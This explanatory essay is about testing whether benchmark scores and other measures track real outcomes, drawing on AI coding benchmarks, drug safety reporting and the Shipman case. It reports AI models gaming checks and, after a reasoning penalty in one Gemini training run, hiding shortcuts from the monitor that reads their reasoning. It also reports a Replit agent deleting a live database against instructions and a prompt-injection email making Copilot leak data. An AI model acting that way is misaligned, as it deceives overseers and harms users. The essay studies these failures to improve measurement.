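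An average can hide a bad proxy, just as it can hide a bad instrument. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) surveys several failures, including a health programme that used patients' costs as a proxy for their need and so enrolled too few Black patients. The proxy failed because people who have trouble getting care cost less than equally ill people who get it.

### A test that leaves out part of the job

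A score may also be accurate for everyone but cover only some of what users need. Tests of AI-written code are a well-studied case. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. As Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains, a model gets a project's code and a problem description, changes the code, and passes if the changed code passes automated tests. But a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also want code that is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and causes no trouble elsewhere.

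In March 2026, METR reported how often maintainers would accept changes that had passed. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of its problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or asked for improvements, and gave a reason.

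Reviewers can be inconsistent, or stricter than the project usually is. To measure this, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, or accepted into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They would presumably accept the same share of a model's changes if those were exactly as good, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68 = 50%.

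On average, the models' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below their automated scores before this adjustment for the reviewers' noise, and 24.2 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the rejections were about style, but in other cases the change broke other code or did not properly fix the problem, and the tests missed these faults. Even when METR counted every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automated tests.

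The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Someone who corrected pytest's score by the average gap would still trust the tests far too much.

The allowance for noise is uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in their projects, or guessed from the style that a model had written other changes.

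METR cautions that the study does not compare AI with people, because each model had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. It also notes that better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automated checks, and the study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the models. METR found that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than automated scores, but considers the evidence weak because the result depends on which models the analysis includes.

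The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so a current model's passing code may not be unacceptable half the time. But the problem may still exist, because a higher score on the same tests cannot show whether a model has improved at things the tests leave out. Code that passes the tests but needs rewriting may save no time, and METR suggests that the gap makes its earlier finding, that AI slowed developers down in early 2025, slightly less surprising.

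Ordinary benchmarks also tend to leave out reliability. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the exam's 544 questions are easy for people and test whether a model can answer correctly every time, including when a question changes slightly.

Consistency matters because the chance of at least one error grows each time a model repeats a task. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. The single-try score suits someone who asks a question once and can check the answer, but a company that has a model process the same kind of form all day needs a consistency score.

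A test's subjects can be as narrow as its scoring. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) points out that mathematics makes up 41% of that exam, an older and much harder benchmark of expert questions. The article advises people who want help with writing or customer service to devise their own tests.

### What happens when people reward the score

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This became known as *Goodhart's law*, and people now use it as a general warning that a measure tends to stop tracking the outcome once people or systems are rewarded for scoring well on it.

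Some of this happens without any cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest test score. Every score reflects both quality and luck, and the winner probably had more luck than most. If quality accounts for half of the variation in scores, a version that scores 6 points above the average is likely to be only 3 points better than average, which is regression to the mean again. The more versions the developer tries, the more the winning score is likely to owe to luck.

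A score becomes less reliable when people or systems learn what raises it, as when public services game their targets. AI models learn this in training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the security company Gray Swan as explaining that a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, while several other companies' models cheated at double-digit rates. A test that tracks real work for one model may therefore be unreliable for another.

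Google has described a case where pressure on a measure made cheating harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, which are tricks that earn a good mark without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in this written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

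Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have reported a modest improvement, and someone who only counted suspicious words would have reported a large one, even though the model was taking about a quarter more shortcuts.

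In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from Google's report that gives its policy of not training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. The general lesson is to keep at least one measure that nobody is rewarded for improving, and to compare it with the rewarded one.

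### How to check a score against outcomes

A software company might put AI-written code into use once it passes automated tests. When its programmers object to code that has passed, the company has to decide whether the tests should overrule them. The same procedure would work for a hospital or an auditor.

The company should first check that the scoring works. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a cybersecurity benchmark whose script cut off every answer at the first line break. One model wrote out its reasoning first, so the script recorded its answers as blank. Fixing this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Users who found that model useful would have been right to distrust its low score. Answer keys can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the official answer was incorrect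 or physically impossible for 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Next, it should draw a random sample of the cases it handles, including some that passed and some that failed. It should not rely on cases that somebody has already questioned, because these contain more errors than the rest. Berriche and colleagues checked 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key and found the key wrong on 23.8% of them, but they warn that this is not the error rate for the benchmarks as a whole. A developer's own sample is not enough either. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in use.

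Experts should then judge each case without knowing the score or who did the work. METR's maintainers did not know who had written the code, but METR told them that it had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis. An expert's opinion is still a proxy, so when the company can wait for the real outcome, such as whether it had to withdraw the code within six months, it should use that instead.

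The experts need checking too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on marking and mentions a study in which 28 people graded programming work with the same marking guide. Their agreement was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when they graded the same work again. The company can measure this noise by mixing in some code that it knows to be good, because it has run for a year without trouble, and some that it knows to be bad, because it had to be withdrawn. If reviewers accept a share *b* of the good code, a share *a* of the bad code and a share *A* of the code under test, then:

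share of tested code that is good = (A − a) ÷ (b − a)

METR's division by 68% is the same formula with *a* set to zero, which assumes that maintainers never accept bad code. This assumption looks roughly right. METR had maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of those problems. But METR did not choose these changes at random, and code that fails its tests may be easier to reject than code with subtler faults.

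Suppose the company's reviewers accept 80% of the good code, 10% of the bad code and 66% of the code that passed the tests. The share of passing code that is good is then (66 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 80%. For every 1,000 changes that pass:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good code | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Bad code | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

A score that is nearly always right can still be wrong quite often when a competent person objects to it. The tests are right for 80% of the code they pass, but a precedence rule applies only when the tests and the reviewer disagree. In those 340 cases, the code is bad 180 times, or 53%. Even if 95% of passing code were good, 19% of the disputed code would be bad.

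These figures need a margin of error. If the company reviewed 200 passing changes, 50 known good ones and 50 known bad ones, the share of good code could plausibly be between 64% and 96%. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 50 known good changes, so adding more of those would narrow the range most.

The company should repeat the calculation for each group that might differ, such as each type of code or, in a hospital, each range of skin tones. It should choose the groups in advance, because anyone who checks enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance.

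Finally, it should repeat the whole exercise on a schedule, and whenever the model, the test or the kind of work changes. Scores can change for reasons unrelated to quality. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run models on SWE-bench Verified, and the models' scores rose significantly. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Models that passed 80% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, some of which had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

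Keeping some test cases secret also helps. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) reports that the organisers hold back a private set of questions to check whether models have merely become good at the public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones has probably learned the public questions specifically.

### What should cost a score its precedence

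The company should set a limit before it sees any results, for example by comparing costs. If a closer look at a disputed change costs £500 and releasing a bad one costs £5,000, the closer look is worth paying for whenever more than 10% of disputed changes are bad, assuming it would find the fault. At 53%, or even 19%, the tests should no longer override a reviewer's objection. If a failure could kill someone, the limit should be far lower.

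If the estimate is below the limit but the margin of error extends above it, the score can still take precedence for minor, reversible decisions while the company reviews more cases. For decisions that could cause serious harm, the whole margin of error should be below the limit. This gives anyone who wants the score to prevail a reason to pay for a large enough sample.

Some results should cost a score its precedence whatever its overall accuracy:

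- If one group is over the limit, the score should lose its precedence for that group, even if the average is fine.
- If a sound trial finds that a treatment improves the score but not the outcome, as CAST did, the score should no longer decide whether that treatment works.
- If the score rises from one round to the next but the experts' blind judgements do not, someone has probably learned to raise the score, and it should lose its precedence until a fresh test replaces it.
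- If the date for the next check passes without one, or the system changes substantially, the precedence should lapse.

A score may still deserve precedence in one direction after losing it in the other. In METR's study, failing the tests was good evidence that code wasn't ready to merge, but passing them was poor evidence that it was. A project could reasonably let failed tests overrule a programmer who likes the code without letting passed tests overrule one who doesn't.

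## Counting observed failures against good test results

Suppose a company uses an AI model to copy amounts from invoices into its accounts. The model got all 300 invoices in a test right, and experts have confirmed that the scoring works. Then an accountant finds a wrong amount. How much this error should count against the 300 correct answers depends on what the company had claimed about the model.

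### What one failure can refute

If the company claimed that the model never gets an amount wrong, a single error disproves the claim, whatever the test result. If it claimed fewer than one error per thousand invoices, a single error is weak evidence against the claim. At exactly one error per thousand, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in 100 invoices, 63% in 1,000 and 99% in 5,000.

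An error within the first ten invoices would be more worrying, because at that rate it would happen only 1% of the time. But this reasoning works only if the company would have heard from the accountant whether or not the model made an error. If 10,000 accountants each try the model on ten invoices, about 100 of them will find an error even if the model makes only one per thousand invoices. Those are the people who complain, and each can truthfully say that the model failed within ten invoices.

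### What a clean test can rule out

If the model gets a share *p* of invoices wrong, its chance of getting *n* invoices in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we look for the *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

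p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, after no failures in *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a surgeon has done an operation 30 times without a certain complication, it could still affect almost one patient in ten, even though the surgeon may feel sure that the operation is safe.

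For the error-free 300-item test, the bound is 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. A company with 50,000 invoices a year could therefore have up to 500 errors a year. To claim fewer than one error per thousand, it would need to test 3,000 invoices without finding an error. A single error in those 3,000 would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per thousand.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will handle in use. Suppose the 300 invoices came from only ten suppliers, and the model either can or cannot read a given supplier's layout. The company has then effectively run only ten trials, and the share of suppliers whose invoices the model can't read could be as high as 26%.

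### Adding the failures from real use

An upper bound is a poor best guess, because the true rate is probably lower. A Bayesian calculation gives an estimate that the company can update as it sees more cases. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. With a flat prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, and the average estimate after *f* failures in *n* trials is:

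(f + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 0 failures in 300 tests, the estimated failure rate is 1 ÷ 302 = 0.33%. If the accountant's colleagues then draw 100 real invoices at random and find that the model got three wrong, the combined total is 3 failures in 400, and the estimate rises to 4 ÷ 402 = 1.0%.

That figure is probably too low, because adding the two sets together assumes that the model fails equally often on both. If three errors fell at random among 400 invoices, the chance that all three would be among the 100 real ones is:

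100/400 × 99/399 × 98/398 = 1.5%

A slightly different Bayesian calculation gives the probability of three or more errors in 100, given the clean test and the flat prior, which is also 1.5%. The better conclusion is that the test does not represent real use, perhaps because real invoices are creased or handwritten. The company should set the test result aside and estimate the error rate from the real invoices alone, which gives about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 8.5%.

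However, 1.5% is not the probability that the test represents use, which depends on how plausible a mismatch was to begin with and how often the model might fail if there is one. Suppose the company initially thought a mismatch was as likely as not and that, if there was one, every error rate up to 10% was equally plausible. The three errors would then raise the probability of a mismatch to about 90%. If it had instead considered every rate up to 100% equally plausible, the same errors would have left the probability slightly below half, because most of those rates would have produced far more than three errors.

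Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when there have been no failures. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives an estimate of 0.17% after the clean test, half the figure from the flat prior. Winkler and his colleagues recommend basing the prior on whatever is already known. If earlier versions of the model made two errors per thousand invoices, and the company gives that record the weight of 1,000 trials, its estimate after the clean test would be 2 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.15%.

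Winkler and colleagues also warn that conservative assumptions can backfire. A cautious manager might treat the 1% upper bound as the model's actual error rate. At that rate, there is an 8% chance of three or more errors in 100 real invoices, so she might dismiss them as bad luck. Her pessimism about the model would make her slower to notice that the test was unrepresentative.

### Faults too rare for a test to show

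Users may also meet a fault that hardly affects the test score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and a fault hits 0.8% of requests and halves its accuracy on them. The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), where it is the share of one model's requests that a routing error initially affected. The halving is an assumption. Overall accuracy becomes:

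0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 40% = 79.68%

The score therefore falls by 0.32 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 questions, the score's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 points, which is four times the drop. Even without a fault, two runs with different questions would typically differ by about 1.4 points.

How big a test would detect the fault reliably? Assume that the company compares one run from before the fault with one from after it, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

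n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0032² ≈ 245,000 questions per run

This assumes that the questions are independent and new each time, and that the fault affects test requests as often as users' requests. If the test runs on servers without the fault, adding more questions will not reveal it.

Asking the same questions in both runs helps because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. The company needs about 77,000 questions if chance alone changes whether the model is right on 10% of them, but only about 2,500 if nothing except the fault changes an answer. Looking for the fault directly takes even fewer requests if faulty responses contain something that a working model never produces, such as a garbled word. By the rule of three, a run of 3 ÷ 0.008 = 375 requests then has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty response.

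A user who sends 100 requests has a 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55% chance of encountering the fault at least once, if faults occur independently. Like the test, she is unlikely to detect it by counting wrong answers, because the fault raises the expected number only from 20 to 20.3.

Faults are easier for her to notice when they come together. Anthropic reports that after one request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Suppose her 100 requests come in five sessions of 20, and the fault hits all of a session or none of it. Her chance of encountering it falls to about 4%, but in an affected session she can expect 12 wrong answers instead of 4. A few users will then be certain that something is broken, while most see no problem. A company that gets such conflicting reports should check whether the people complaining share a server, a product or a type of request before it dismisses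 their complaints as noise.

### Reports without a denominator

So far the company has known how many cases its staff checked, but often an organisation has only the complaints. Drug regulators have the most experience with this problem. Until 2026, the FDA processed about 6 million reports of harm a year in seven databases. In March 2026 it began to replace those databases with a single system that publishes reports in real time.

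A lawsuit or a company's support programme for patients can inflate the count, as can publicity and duplicate reports, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. Many harms go unreported. The reports often lack details such as the dose or the patient's other medicines, so the reader cannot tell what else might have caused the harm.

Because regulators don't have a reliable rate, they compare reports with other reports. This is *disproportionality analysis*. Imagine these reports about a new drug:

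| | Liver injury | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 5% of the reports about the new drug and 1% of those about other drugs. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of 5. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents* uses a common threshold, which counts a ratio above 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases.

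The ratio does not measure how dangerous the drug is, because it can change while the risk to the liver stays the same. If a television programme about liver injury prompts 40 more reports of old cases, the ratio rises to 13.6. If the drug also causes nausea and patients send in 3,600 reports of it, liver injury falls to 0.5% of the drug's reports and the ratio falls to 0.5, so the signal disappears.

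*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reviews comparisons of such ratios with risks measured in proper studies, and describes the correlations as moderate to weak. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* discusses a more favourable comparison, which found a significant correlation for 15 pairs of drugs and harms. But the researchers chose pairs that already had good evidence of harm, which probably made the method look better than it is.

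A signal is therefore a reason to investigate. The FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter and warns that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the drug has the listed risk. The agency may later change the drug's label, restrict or suspend its sale, collect more data, or decide that no action is needed.

In 2023, FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs, a group that includes the weight-loss medicine Wegovy. Individual trials had not shown a link, but each had so few cases that its estimate was very uncertain. FDA (2026) therefore combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients in total, and found no increased risk. It also compared over a million people who had started a GLP-1 drug with about as many who had started a different diabetes medicine, and found no increase in self-harm. In January 2026, it asked manufacturers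 to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three of the drugs.

Regulators have sometimes withdrawn medicines without waiting for a comparison. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, which covers withdrawals between 1953 and 2013, case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the medicines. The share has fallen to 35% since 2000, though there were few recent withdrawals to count. These figures show what evidence regulators relied on, but not how many of the withdrawals were justified.

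### When one report settles the cause

Some reports need no comparison group, because the harm itself shows what caused it. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds:

- The injury contains the drug. A kidney stone made almost entirely of triamterene, a blood-pressure medicine, could not have formed without it.
- The place or pattern of the injury gives the cause away, as when aspirin held in the mouth leaves an ulcer where it touched.
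- A test on the patient reproduces the damage. For a suspected reaction to a drug and sunlight, doctors can apply patches with and without the drug, and expose some of them to ultraviolet light.
- The patient has an infection with the same organism that doctors find in the medicine.

The conditions for a definitive report are strict. A stone that contains only a little triamterene doesn't meet them, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. Even a definitive report establishes only that the drug can cause the harm. Aronson and Hauben say that measuring how often it does would still take further studies.

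The same reasoning applies to software. If a log shows that an AI agent issued the command to delete a database, and the database disappeared at that moment, the owner can tell without a trial that the agent deleted it. The owner can then reject any claim that the agent never deletes data, but still doesn't know whether to expect this once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. A user's report that the agent "has become careless" has no comparable log entry behind it, so checking it requires counting cases.

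### A register of AI agent failures

The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of public reports about AI agents, is a counterpart to the drug regulators' databases. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate reports, of which 115 were duplicates. Counting the duplicates as separate events would have overstated the total by nearly a quarter.

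The 487 remaining records include both reported harms and demonstrated vulnerabilities. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but there was no record of harm to a customer. The registry counts only the Replit case as realised harm.

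In total, 184 records (38%) involved realised harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that agents do harm 38% of the time:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the developer or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records involving harm would fall, even if agents were just as dangerous. Individual publishers also have a large effect on this share. Among records of generative AI systems that took the action themselves, 24% involved harm, but the figure rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten largest sources.

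The same problem undermines a comparison between fully autonomous agents and assistants that act only when a user asks. Within that group, 54% of records about autonomous agents involved harm, against 8% for assistants. This gap mostly reflects how people found the problems, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants came from vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which by definition rarely involve harm. It is therefore not evidence that autonomy makes agents more harmful.

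The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a security test of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of these cases covers the registry's 92 failures that happened without an attacker, such as destructive commands that nobody had asked for. An agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still delete a user's files unprompted. A developer can add tests for this kind of failure without knowing how often it happens, then use them to measure the rate.

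One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them with the labels visible, so the study does not measure how well independent reviewers would agree. The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in how the incidents look.

### Keeping a running count

People usually receive evidence of failures one case at a time. If they wait for a formal study, they may act too late, but running a new statistical test after every case will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each year, someone who does nothing wrong has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 years.

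A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that allows for this. After each period, the monitor adds points if there were many failures and subtracts them if there were few. The total never goes below zero, so a long good record cannot build up credit that hides a later problem. If the total crosses a threshold chosen in advance, someone investigates. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) traces the approach to weapons factories in the Second World War.

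For a chart designed to detect a doubling of a doctor's death rate, the points for each year are:

0.69 × observed deaths − expected deaths

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the formula compares how well a doubled rate and a normal rate explain the year's count. Suppose we expect ten of a doctor's patients to die at home each year, and the threshold is 3. A year with ten deaths scores −3.1, so the total stays at zero. A year with 18 deaths scores +2.5, which is below the threshold. If 17 patients die the next year, that year scores +1.8 and the total reaches 4.3. This sets off the alarm, although neither year would have done so alone.

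Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester whose patients adored him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Number on Doctor's Toll*. A public inquiry concluded that he had killed about 250 of them, according to the Health Foundation. Many were elderly women who died at home. Each family knew Shipman well and saw a single death that seemed plausible, and few people could have known how many others there had been.

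After Shipman's arrest in 1998, Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected based on other local doctors. Among patients aged 65 or over who died at home or in the surgery, he found 175 more deaths of women and 49 more deaths of men than expected. Spiegelhalter and Best note that this excess almost exactly matched the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed. They report that a CUSUM could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, when at least 150 of his known victims were still alive.

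That date is the optimistic estimate. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a closely related method that would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and on which doctors he was compared with. The later date is only a year before his arrest. But nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors, so no alarm could have gone off.

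In 1998 another family doctor, Linda Reynolds, warned the coroner about the high number of cremations among Shipman's patients and how often he seemed to be present when they died. According to The Independent's *Police made basic errors in Shipman case, inquiry told*, she knew of eight deaths in a short time at which he had been present, but had witnessed only three in her own 19-year career. An undertaker shared her concern. The police dropped their investigation after four weeks, and Shipman killed at least three more women. His patients trusted him because of how he treated them, which gave them no information about his death rate. Reynolds had a count and something to compare it with, so her observation deserved much more weight than theirs.

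Monitoring every doctor would have produced many false alarms. When researchers at Imperial College London tried a CUSUM on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999, 12 crossed the threshold. One was Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At that rate, about 320 of the roughly 27,000 doctors in England and Wales would have triggered an alarm, nearly all of them innocent. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore regard the method as a screening tool that should lead to cautious investigation.

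The more indicators an organisation monitors, the more false alarms it gets. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) describes a system that watched over 200,000 indicators for excess deaths. If each had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 200 would give one. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of false alarms but delays the true ones.

Combining doctors into groups causes the opposite problem. Suppose a murderer causes ten extra deaths a year in a practice where we would expect 50. The 60 deaths score 0.69 × 60 − 50, or about −8, so a chart designed to detect a doubling in deaths would move away from an alarm. A chart designed to detect a smaller increase could detect the extra deaths, but more slowly and with more false alarms.

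Better estimates of expected deaths help reduce false alarms like those the care homes caused. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) applies this to heart surgery by basing the points for each operation on the patient's own risk. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.67 points when the patient's risk was 2% but only 0.36 when it was 40%. Surgeons are therefore less likely to set off an alarm merely because they accept the sickest patients.

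The company with the invoices could use the same method. Suppose it expects one error in 300 and wants to know if the rate has tripled. Each error adds 1.1 points and each correct invoice subtracts 0.0067. With a threshold of 3, three errors within 47 invoices would set off an alarm, but three spread evenly over 100 would not. The company also needs a random sample, or all the invoices, because complaints alone would set off an alarm almost at once.

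### Weighting failures by severity

All these methods count failures as if they were equally bad. The Agent Incident Registry gives one record to each event or campaign, however many people it harmed. A plain count can therefore favour the more dangerous of two systems. Suppose the company compares two later models on 100,000 invoices:

| Failure | Cost of each | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
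| Misspelt supplier's name | £5 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong amount | £500 | 100 | 80 |
| Large payment to a fraudster | £50,000 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total cost** | | **£115,000** | **£197,500** |

The new model makes about half as many errors, but its errors cost 72% more in total. The company would see this only if it multiplied the number of failures of each kind by the cost per failure and then added up the results.

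The most costly failures are often the rarest, and the difference between one and three payments to fraudsters could easily be luck. By the rule of three, the company would need 100,000 invoices without such a payment to show that the rate is below three per 100,000. Its test of 300 invoices with no failures rules out only rates above 1,000 per 100,000.

Testing the dangerous cases separately can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. If a model catches all 300 fraudulent invoices in a special test, it probably misses fewer than 1% of them, which is fewer than one in 100,000 of all invoices. Those 300 cases can therefore replace 300,000 ordinary ones, as long as the frauds in the test are as hard to spot as the real ones.

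## Third check: do people who overrule the score do better than it?

Even a score that predicts the outcome well is wrong in some cases, and people who overrule it believe they have found one. So an organisation that has measured its score's accuracy still needs to know how often its staff are right when they disagree with the score.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose there are only two options, such as releasing some code or holding it back, and the two possible mistakes cost the same. Whenever a person overrules the score, one of them is right and the other is wrong, so overrides improve decisions only if more than half of them are right. If the score is right in a share *s* of all cases, and people overrule it in a share *d* and are right in a share *q* of those overrides, the accuracy of the final decisions is:

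s + d × (2q − 1)

If a score is 80% accurate and somebody overrules a random 10% of its recommendations, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, because the score was wrong in only a fifth of the overruled cases. To break even, the person has to pick out cases in which the score is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. The software company's reviewers in the second check did slightly better than that. The score was wrong in 53% of the cases they objected to, so following their 340 objections per 1,000 changes would raise accuracy from 80% to 82%.

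When the two mistakes have different costs, the share of overrides that must be right is:

cost of a wrong override ÷ (cost of a wrong override + benefit of a right one)

If the benefit of catching a child's collapse in time is 50 times the harm of an unnecessary review, parents who ask for a review need to be right only about 2% of the time. The Australian carers who voiced concern were right 6.9% of the time. The score would have flagged some of their children anyway, but a review could easily be worthwhile even though most of these carers were wrong. On the same assumption, someone cancelling a review triggered by the score would have to be right about 98% of the time.

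### The case for binding scores

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known case for following the score in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, experts think the facts over, often in a meeting. In the mechanical method, a formula or table combines them, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better, according to extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He was cautious because nearly all the studies predicted reoffending, recovery from psychosis, or success in training.

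Meehl argued the case again in 1989 with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, and the evidence kept growing. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarised a meta-analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8 (6%), and the other 64 were roughly ties.

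In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and in no study did the formula have more information than the experts. Experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula. The eight studies in which experts beat the formula had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not name a field in which people should expect to do so. They attributed the eight results to chance and the experts' extra information.

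Grove and Meehl rejected the argument that the two methods complement each other. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject him, and it should follow whichever method is right more often. They counted ties in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. They added that clinicians who consider themselves exceptions should produce a track record.

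This is strong evidence against assuming that experts know better, but it does not quite settle what to do about overrides. An expert who has not seen the score may make different mistakes from one who has seen it and is deciding whether to depart from it. One early study in Meehl's book looked at both situations. Fourteen counsellors interviewed new students for 45 minutes to an hour and predicted their first-year marks. Eleven were less accurate than a formula with two inputs, and the other three did not beat it significantly. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was of only borderline significance. Knowing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

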